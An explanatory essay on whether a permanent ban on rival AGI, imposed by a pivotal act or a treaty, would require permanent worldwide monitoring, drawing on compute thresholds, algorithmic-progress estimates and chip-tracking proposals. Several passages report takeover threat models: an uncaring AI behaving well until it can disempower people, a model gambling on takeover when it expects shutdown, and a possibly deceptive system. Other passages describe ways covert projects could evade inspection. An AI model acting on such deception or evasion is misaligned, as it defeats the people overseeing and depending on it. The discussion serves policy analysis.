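# Would a permanent ban on rival AGI need permanent worldwide monitoring?

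## What is a pivotal act, and what would a ban on rival AGI have to prevent?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is a single large action that removes the danger of somebody building an AI that escapes human control. Usually the idea is that one group builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), keeps it under control, and uses it to stop everyone else from building another. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If the act works, the result is a lasting ban on building AGI without the enforcer's permission. Other people hope to reach the same ban by treaty. Either way, somebody has to enforce it, and that seems to require a monitoring regime, meaning the inspections, sensors, reporting duties and intelligence work that keep the ban in force. It is less clear whether the regime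 would have to be worldwide and permanent.

### What it takes to build an AGI

An AGI is an AI that performs at human level or above across all cognitive work. A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main reason for wanting to ban AGI is that it might quickly produce ASI, since AI research is cognitive work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore want to halt progress before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research. They instead define superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

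Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model does well on a mass of examples. Running the trained model is called inference. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip performs just under 10^15 of these a second, and the size of a cluster of mixed chips is commonly given in "H100-equivalents". At full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about 12 days, or nearer a month at the speeds chips reach in practice. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

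Training on that scale occupies many expensive chips for weeks, so an inspector has some hope of finding them. Running a finished model takes far fewer. It therefore matters a lot whether the ban comes before or after the first dangerous model. Scher and colleagues designed their controls to prevent training, and they concede that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive methods.

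A rival project, meaning any attempt to build AGI that the enforcer has not authorised, needs chips, methods and skilled labour. Chips are the easiest to watch because so few companies can make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Methods and software, which are less tangible, include the model's design, the training procedure and the preparation of the data. Improvements in these, known as algorithmic progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. A developer could therefore get around a ban on large training runs alone by using better methods to gain more capability from the compute it is allowed.

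Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, but AI systems have begun to do the same work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked its AI model, Claude, to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. An enforcer who watched only people would miss a growing part of the research.

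### Has somebody built one already?

Some people think AGI already exists. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It uses tests that researchers had proposed beforehand, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between requests.

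The doubters have a different standard for AGI. George Musser interviewed several of them in September for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were not very good.

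Mathematics gives a clearer measure. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

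A ban could work without settling who is right about the word. Scher and colleagues would presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the permitted limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

### Why one uncontrolled AGI would be enough

In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that a system's intelligence does not determine what it wants. Whatever it wants, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a system that does not care about people has a reason to disempower them, and a reason to behave well until it can. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to give such a system the right goals reliably. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his view the first serious failure here would kill everyone, including the engineers. A sufficiently capable system would not need its own army or factories to begin with,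 because an internet connection and some people willing to do paid work might be enough.

If that is right, it does not matter who builds the AGI or where. A careful laboratory that holds back does not protect anyone from a careless one that goes ahead. Yudkowsky estimates that about two years after the leader gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too.

The argument can be persuasive even to someone who doesn't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they describe as common among experts. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. If, for illustration, every project to reach AGI carried an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk from six projects,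 Yudkowsky's leader and the five who follow, would be 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. Real projects copy one another's methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. But each new builder would add to the risk unless their outcomes were perfectly correlated.

This sets an unusual standard for a ban, because Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one failure. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four and still has a good reputation. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built the bomb, and North Korea left it and did the same.

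The assumption most open to challenge is that nobody could contain a second AGI. The owners of a controlled AGI might be able to use it to defend everyone against uncontrolled ones. If so, an imperfect ban would still be worth having, and the monitoring could be much looser. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, likely including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that there may be a dangerous period even where defence eventually wins. They allow that defenders might eventually harden all critical computer systems. Their answer gives good reasons not to rely on defence but doesn't prove that defence would fail, and a reader who is more hopeful about it will want a weaker ban, or none.

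### The pivotal act

In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky calls for a "pivotal use" of AGI, meaning some very large task, done with an AGI while few actors have one, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI, one whose goals are not safe for humanity. He argues that building a safe AI is not enough, since a sponge is also safe but does nothing to stop the next laboratory. He also argues that no weak and harmless system could do the job, because if so modest a measure would work, people could take it now without waiting for AI.

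His stock example is "burn all GPUs", or sometimes "melt all GPUs" (GPUs are the graphics processors that do most AI computation). He says in the same essay that he does not advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the necessary act would have to be, though readers have often taken it for a plan. Elsewhere he has called it unrealistic. The imagined method is a swarm of microscopic machines that hunts down chips all over the Earth, and making that safe would be harder than the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He has not said publicly what that easier act is, so anyone examining the idea has to work with an example he rejects.

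The formal definition of "pivotal act" is on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky wrote the term up there in 2015, and it spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, according to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. At first "pivotal" covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including the destruction of humanity by an AI. This confused people, and in November 2021 a colleague corrected the article with Yudkowsky's agreement. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now reserves the term for actions that make a large *positive* difference on that timescale, and puts the disasters under "existential catastrophe".

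The article compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few cards are aces. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. Most cards don't affect the aces still to come, and the article lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as events that would not be pivotal. A pivotal card stops the deal or greatly improves the odds of a red ace over a black one.

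Pivotal acts in this sense include more than bans. Arbital also lists making some humans much more intelligent, and copying human minds into computers where they could think faster. For rival projects, the listed act is to "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", ideally only temporarily. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, without explaining why. Perhaps this is because such a government improves the odds only while it keeps working.

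### Three ways to get a ban

One actor with a controlled AGI could impose a ban on the rest of the world. This is the pivotal act proper. Its difficulties are political as well as technical, and Yudkowsky admits that he does not see how any laboratory would get into a position to do it, since neither its owners nor its government would knowingly go along. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that an institution does harm just by being willing to carry out such an act, and that this harm might outweigh the benefit or stop the act from ever happening. It supports a large change of course by humanity for the sake of safety, but objects to getting the whole change from a single agent.

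A dominant state or coalition could also impose a ban without using AGI, through its control of the chip supply and sanctions or force. Alternatively, states could agree to a ban by treaty, with each accepting the limits it wants others to keep.

In practice the last two overlap. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, and they expect nearly all other countries to join, some reluctantly and some after economic sanctions. Washington and Beijing would see this as a treaty, but it might look a lot like an order to a country that would rather stay out. David Abecassis, one of the four authors, has described the plan as a defensive military coalition and compares it with past alliances between enemies against an urgent common threat.

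However the ban begins, people can make new chips and think of better methods afterwards, so whoever is in charge has to keep enforcing it.

The most detailed public blueprint for doing so is this same draft agreement. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published it on 18 November 2025, with article-by-article commentary and precedents from arms control. A conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) followed in July 2026. The parties would cap the size of training runs, put all but small clusters of AI chips under inspection, and restrict some research. These limits would last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. In 2025 they believed the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that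 further progress in AI could undermine it and said that the political will did not exist. The draft proposes a treaty rather than a pivotal act. After a pivotal act, only the enforcer has an AGI, whereas under the draft nobody is to have one, and the two leading powers must submit to inspection like the rest. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the monitoring would involve, but much weaker evidence about who would be entitled to impose it.

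## Why would one decisive act not be enough?

Suppose the act has worked, and nobody except the enforcer has an AGI or is close to building one. The case for watching the world afterwards has four premises:

1. The means of building an AGI survive the act, or people can recreate them.
2. Sooner or later somebody will want to use them.
3. One successful rival project defeats the ban.
4. The enforcer can stop an attempt only if it detects the attempt in time.

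If all four stay true, the enforcer has to keep looking for attempts to build a rival AGI for as long as the ban lasts. Avoiding that monitoring would require a way to make at least one of the four false.

### What the act leaves behind

Yudkowsky's stock example, the machines that melt GPUs, already includes monitoring. In 2021, in the online discussion under his published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he wrote that melting the world's GPU farms counts as pivotal if the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development then stops until somebody chooses to unlock it. Without this restriction, the act causes only a short and costly delay. The machines he described would surveil the whole Earth to find their targets.

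Other participants doubted that even this would be enough. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can do much of the work of GPUs, and one commenter recalled research in which a farm of CPUs had kept up with the GPUs of its day. Chip designers could also work out how the machines recognise a GPU and change their designs to avoid detection. Another participant replied that the enforcer might need further moves, but that anyone able to carry out the original act could also make them. This reasonably answers the worry that the ban would fail, but it gives up the idea of a single act, and the enforcer would have to know what the chip designers were doing to choose the right further move.

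Switching to CPUs would at least take time. In a later debate about the same example, one participant estimated that GPUs were about 20 times better than CPUs for AI work, and that the computation needed to reach a given AI result halved every 16 months. At that rate, closing the gap would take a little over four halvings, or roughly six years. The participant thought decades were more realistic, because the past rate of improvement depended on researchers having GPUs to experiment with.

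Skills can also die out. Engineers built each F-1 engine for the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon by hand, and no document recorded all its quirks. If an enforcer closed the whole advanced chip industry for a generation, restarting it might be very hard. This is probably the best reason to think the means of building AGI might not survive. But closing the industry would also make any hidden chips more valuable than they are now, when AI chips are plentiful. A secret stock of 100,000 GPUs, which gives its owner little advantage today, could give a decisive one if nobody else had any.

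A single act would probably miss some of its targets. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed perhaps a tenth of them, although its makers knew exactly which machines to target. Even a cooperative search would miss some chips. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and account for their chips. The group estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world's AI chips were equivalent to ten million Nvidia H100s, the missing 1.5% would be equivalent to 150,000. An owner who had all of them in one place could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in about a day.

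### Who would want to rebuild?

Most governments and companies might accept the ban, but the argument holds if even one does not. The better the ban works, the more a cheater stands to gain, since almost nobody else would have an AGI. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, predicted that if the United States gave up AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

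Imposing the ban by force could give others another motive to break it. *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, criticizes the usual argument for a pivotal act, which Critch had heard from dozens of people. Critch more or less accepts that other projects are dangerous, but denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy their hardware. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. The outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company need not do everything itself at the last minute.

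Critch thinks that even planning such an act does harm. Other developers come to fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Inside the group planning the act, people start to distrust colleagues who question it. Once the group has a powerful system, its members feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere, and the system might be deceptive.

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as an AGI loose on the internet or a state building one recklessly, as long as the AGI developers don't plan the destruction themselves. Whoever held this ability would still have to detect the emergency, so his alternative changes who does the monitoring but does not make it unnecessary.

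Yudkowsky replied that this sounded impossible in real life, and suggested first trying to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Another critic pointed out that the world had not banned that research despite alarming demonstrations and many proposals. About a year later, the same critic conceded some ground because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development.

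A commenter on Critch's essay asked what the team should do after it melts the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself against all of them, they would destroy it, rebuild the factories and carry on in a more hostile world. The person who replied agreed that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested that propaganda written by an AGI might keep governments friendly, or that the machines that melt the GPUs might be nearly impossible to eradicate. He offered these only as illustrations, and the commenter expected people to find a way around whatever definition of "GPU" the machines used.

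The act might also change people's minds. Some participants in these debates thought it would prove how dangerous AI research is. One proposal is for a controlled superintelligence to demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger and switch itself off, leaving people to choose regulation for themselves. Such a demonstration might greatly reduce the number of people who want to rebuild, but it could replace monitoring only if it persuaded every group able to build an AGI, including groups that do not exist yet.

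### Would one success be enough?

According to *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, whether prevention is necessary depends on what sort of weapon would decide a conflict between advanced AI systems. For prevention to be necessary, the weapon would have to favour attackers over defenders, or allow a slightly more intelligent side to beat a better-equipped one. It would also have to be cheap to develop and use, or easy to develop in secret. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated industry, so governments have been able to limit them to about nine states.

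The essay finds it likely that some weapon fits the description, because a defender has to be ready for every available weapon and an attacker can pick the most favourable one. Even if defence had the advantage at first, the next generation of AI systems would soon find new weapons. A reader objected that by this reasoning Russia should easily have demolished Ukraine. The essay answers that aggressors usually want to take things rather than annihilate people, and that Russia does have the nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine if it wanted to. Its author remains unsure, and history is weak evidence either way.

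The first uncontrolled AIs may also be beatable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a model which expects its developer to shut it down might gamble on a takeover while it is still weak, or might misjudge its chances. Even so, Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects controlled AGIs to fail as a defence in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them enough and partly because they would lack resources. People would have some options of their own, but unattractive ones. Import AI (2025) lists several from a paper by the research organisation RAND, including nuclear weapons, destroying the internet and sending other AI systems into the fight.

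A commenter on Plan A argued that a rival AGI would have to build robots and factories before it became a serious threat, unless it could invent devastating weapons in a basement. Other countries would probably notice these and bomb them. This would give the enforcer a second chance to stop the rival, but only if somebody was watching for the factories. If defence is this feasible, inspectors might be able to look for fewer and larger things, but they would still be needed.

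### Catching an attempt in time

An actor's breakout time is the time between its decision to break the ban and its success in building AGI. To stop a project, the enforcer must notice it and respond within that time. If breakout takes a year and a response takes three months, the enforcer has nine months to notice the project. That period would shrink if building AGI came to require less compute.

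An enforcer that detects a rival project only in its final stage may have very little time to stop it. Plan A's default forecast, as quoted in an unofficial *Executive summary*, puts only two months between an AI that outperforms the top human experts and a superintelligence. The enforcer would have to confirm the evidence, decide what to do and act within those two months.

An attempt to build a rival AGI could fail without being detected because the available equipment cannot do the job. This is the hope behind permanently altered chips, and it challenges the argument for permanent monitoring more seriously than deterrence does. Fear of punishment might prevent people from trying, but mostly if they expect to be caught, so deterrence depends on monitoring too.

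### Can something other than human inspectors do it?

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would give the whole task to an AGI as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in physical space, and would control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking any technology that threatened its work, and handing over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. In the journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considered a nanny that would hold off superintelligence for ever.

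This is monitoring on a larger scale than any treaty proposes, even if no human inspector takes part. When critics said that the surveillance technology would be too hard to build, Goertzel replied that surveillance was advancing quickly anyway, without disputing that the nanny would need it. Asked how the nanny would recognise a dangerous project, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Such an enforcer would certainly have to watch for dangerous projects, whether or not it counted as a government.

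Somebody would also have to build the nanny safely. *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought this would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a fully "friendly" superintelligence, whose goals are good for humanity. Goertzel considered the nanny much easier, because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. Even if he is right about the difficulty, people would still have to trust one system with surveillance of the entire world, and he admitted that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of staying open to correction.

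In principle, the enforcer could replace continuous monitoring with regular worldwide searches, destroying all AI chips each time without asking who owns them or why. It might have years between searches if it also destroyed the chip factories, but only months if it left them standing, since an existing production line takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The enforcer would still need to find every chip and factory, including hidden ones, and to tell AI chips from other chips unless it was willing to destroy nearly all computers.

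Plan A instead uses destruction as a threat. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, along with new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the new computing power would be disabled or destroyed before it could be used in a race. This makes a collapse less dangerous, but it doesn't address undeclared chips.

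Altering the world's chips so that they could not train an AGI comes closest to removing the need for monitoring, because nobody would need to know what the chips' owners were doing. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a limited version for phones and personal computers. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of all such devices now in use to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. If production grew enough to make this easier, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander argues that the owners would need no licence or inspection.

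This is much harder for the powerful chips in data centres, because they also have many legitimate uses. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, someone who advised the US government on chip export controls describes spending months looking for a mechanism that would block only dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy and freedom, and concluding that there was probably none. A chip that cannot train AI at all may be easier to make, but it would also prevent data centres from doing permitted training.

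Even with a perfect design, somebody would have to check that every factory made only the altered chips, that nobody built an unregistered factory, and that nobody kept or restored the old kind. That monitoring would have to be worldwide, but it could leave most computer users alone and focus on a few manufacturers, at least while advanced chips remain as hard to make as they are now.

### How reliable would the ban have to be?

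Let *p* be the chance that a rival project succeeds in a given year. If *p* never changes and each year is independent of the others, the ban survives *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Small yearly risks add up quickly:

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
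| 0.3% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

A ban with a 1% risk of failing each year will more likely than not fail within 70 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, its yearly risk has to be about 0.1%. Any constant risk above zero makes failure certain in the long run, so a permanent ban would need the risk to keep falling. If the risk began at 1% and fell steadily, halving every decade, the ban would have about an 86% chance of never failing.

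*p* can be split into three factors: the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that an attempt would succeed if left alone, and the chance that the enforcer misses it or responds too late. For illustration, if somebody makes a serious attempt every five years and half of these would succeed if left alone, then without monitoring *p* is 10% and the ban will probably fail within seven years. To get *p* down to 0.1%, the enforcer has to stop 99 out of 100 attempts. Persuasion would reduce the number of attempts, and altered chips would reduce their chance of success. If together these cut the risk tenfold, stopping nine out of ten attempts would be enough.

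The formula treats the risk as constant, which is unlikely. *Executive summary* attributes to Plan A the view that a longer pause gives some defector more chance of secretly developing a superintelligence, and the advances in AI methods that worry Scher and colleagues would also raise the risk. If *p* began at 0.1% but doubled every decade, the ban would have about a 65% chance of lasting 50 years and a 16% chance of lasting 70. But monitoring may also improve. Plan A predicts that lie detectors and better verification will make it possible to be very confident, by 2040, that no covert project exists.

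The risks in different years are also not independent. If somebody publishes a cheaper way to train an AGI, the risk goes up in every later year. A war could distract the enforcer and encourage several rivals at once. Uncertainty about *p* also matters, but it makes the ban somewhat more likely to last than the average risk suggests. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the average is just over 1%, and the formula gives the ban a 35% chance of surviving a century. The true chance is 52%, because in half the cases the ban is very reliable.

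Perhaps most importantly, *p* counts only rival projects and leaves out the risk that the enforcer collapses. Plan A points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, collapsed after thirty years. If bans last thirty years on average, the yearly risk of collapse is about 3%, or thirty times the target for rival projects. Plan A says that even a well-run complete pause could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Better chip inspections would do little to reduce this risk unless they also helped hold the agreement together.

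Nobody knows the real value of *p*. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Even if *p* stayed constant, an enforcer would need about 3,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it was no higher than 0.1%.

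## How fast would the amount of hardware to be watched shrink?

The yearly risk *p* would rise if rival projects came to need less hardware, because more people could afford an attempt and a small attempt is easier to hide. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors can't measure training runs on hardware they haven't found, so the draft also puts every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under inspection. These thresholds stay fixed until someone lowers them, even as developers learn to do more with 16 H100s.

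Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, but better chips don't. Because the draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. But better chips also make the same computing power cheaper, smaller and more energy-efficient, so more people can buy it and it is harder to detect.

### What a threefold yearly gain does to the limit

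Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The total reduction between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

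If the smallest dangerous training run takes *C* FLOP when the ban begins, and methods improve *r*-fold a year, it takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. In the draft, Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat runs 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers (FP8), which roughly doubles the chips' maximum speed, and achieves half of that maximum. Each chip then performs just under 10^15 operations a second. The cluster needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 7.3 days to reach 10^22.

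Now suppose that 10^24 FLOP is just enough to train something dangerous on the day the ban begins. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, in log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. The 16 H100s that would have needed two years at the start could then finish in a week, and a single H100 could finish in about 117 days. To make a cheat wait two years again, the enforcer would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to 0.16, which is less computing power than one top gaming card has today.

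Hardware gets cheaper in the meantime. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. After 4.2 years at that rate, the computing power of one H100 would cost less than $6,000. The cheat's hardware bill would have fallen from about $500,000 to that amount, and the training run would finish six times sooner.

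*From AGI to ASI* also puts the growth of "effective compute", which combines better methods, better chips and rising investment, at about tenfold a year. That figure suits forecasts for the richest companies, but it would overstate the progress of a hidden project, which could not increase its spending 2.5-fold every year without attracting attention.

### Is threefold a year right?

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, puts many tests of AI on one scale of capability. Its main statistical method gives about a sixfold reduction a year in the training compute needed for a given capability. The researchers also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. They found reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of around tenfold, but call this second method quite unreliable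 because they had so little data.

The highest serious estimate is Aaron Scher's, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of tests, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Weighting the lines by his own judgement, he found that the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, halving every two months. His overall guess was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. One commenter on the post thought 60-fold was an overestimate for several reasons, but also thought threefold was too low.

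Other methods give results closer to the original figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Unlike Ho's 2024 estimate, this figure includes some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

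Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls about tenfold a year, which is higher than his earlier estimate. He puts an 80% chance on the rate being between twofold and 50-fold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, he says his answer might change from day to day. He also admits that his 2024 paper wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which could have made its result far too high or far too low. He puts more trust in the general agreement that the fall is severalfold a year. One simple comparison supports it. Gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a fall of twofold to fivefold a year.

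Scher's figure measures how fast followers can repeat what a leader has already done. Followers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation does not make a model more capable than the one it learns from, so if the ban begins before anyone has an AGI, rivals have no AGI to distill. After a pivotal act the enforcer has one, and anyone who obtained enough of its outputs, or stole its weights, could save a great deal of compute. The faster estimates are therefore more worrying for a pivotal act than for a treaty.

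All these figures concern training. The price of running a finished model is also falling, partly for other reasons, and is easily confused with the cost of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls fivefold to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and for cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with two others, including one from Epoch AI, and all three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three describes the cost of running models and another the cost of training them. Lower running costs would matter most to an enforcer after a dangerous model had leaked.

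The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The last column assumes that hardware also gets 1.5 times cheaper each year.

| Yearly fall in training compute needed | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | Years until the cost of the computation falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

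Hardware gains make a large difference when methods improve slowly and almost none when they improve fast.

### How little compute could an AGI need?

The example assumed that 10^24 FLOP was just enough to be dangerous, but nobody knows whether it is. Estimates of the minimum often start from the human brain. A report by Joseph Carlsmith gives a central estimate of about 10^15 operations a second to match the brain, which is close to the speed of one H100 in the example. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who has learned for that long has used about 10^24 FLOP. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a range of 10^23 to 10^25. Critics of an indefinite pause have used the 10^24 figure to argue that a pause would eventually need very intrusive surveillance, since that much computation already cost only about a million dollars in 2023.

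Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives an even lower estimate. He believes that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI and that a simpler, far more efficient kind has yet to be discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, which has roughly the same structure throughout and is built from instructions that fit into a fairly small genome, yet learns language, science and how to run a company. He guesses that a human-level AGI of this type would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch.

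In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far fewer than its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. Those 100 billion bits are about 12 gigabytes, which a gaming graphics card can hold.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which finished training that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by common estimates. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about two weeks, so the draft's limits would be useless as soon as somebody found the algorithm. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence, and that knowing what every giant data centre was running would help only slightly. Scher and colleagues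 concede that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded.

There are good reasons to think AGI needs far more training compute than the brain-based figure. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is 100 times the brain-based figure, and many researchers still don't regard the results as AGI. A newborn brain also has a head start from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In a 2020 forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra's highest estimate of the training compute needed was about 10^41 FLOP, a rough figure for all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution.

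Counting operations may also overstate what chips can do. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that a brain performs about one operation for each byte of memory it moves, whereas a GPU performs 100 to 1,000. If moving data is what limits learning, it would take hundreds of GPUs to do the work that the FLOP count attributes to one. Even so, the essay predicts that AGI will need only about as much training compute as GPT-4.

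The brain shows that efficient learning is possible but not how to achieve it, and researchers have looked for a way for decades. Byrnes replies that a very hard problem can still have a simple solution. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. He thinks language models will probably help researchers find the efficient algorithm, but only as one more useful tool.

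A new method would probably need more than a gaming card at first. One researcher discussing Byrnes's argument expected the first versions to be inefficient and to run on large clusters. The researcher also expected them to automate much of AI research there more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence at home. Under a ban with working inspections, that stage would be illegal and fairly visible, so the ban might stop the method from maturing unless someone developed it entirely on small machines.

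### Would progress continue under a ban?

Methods improved this fast while thousands of people worked on them openly and leading developers' computing budgets grew fourfold or fivefold a year. A successful ban would end both the open research and the budget growth.

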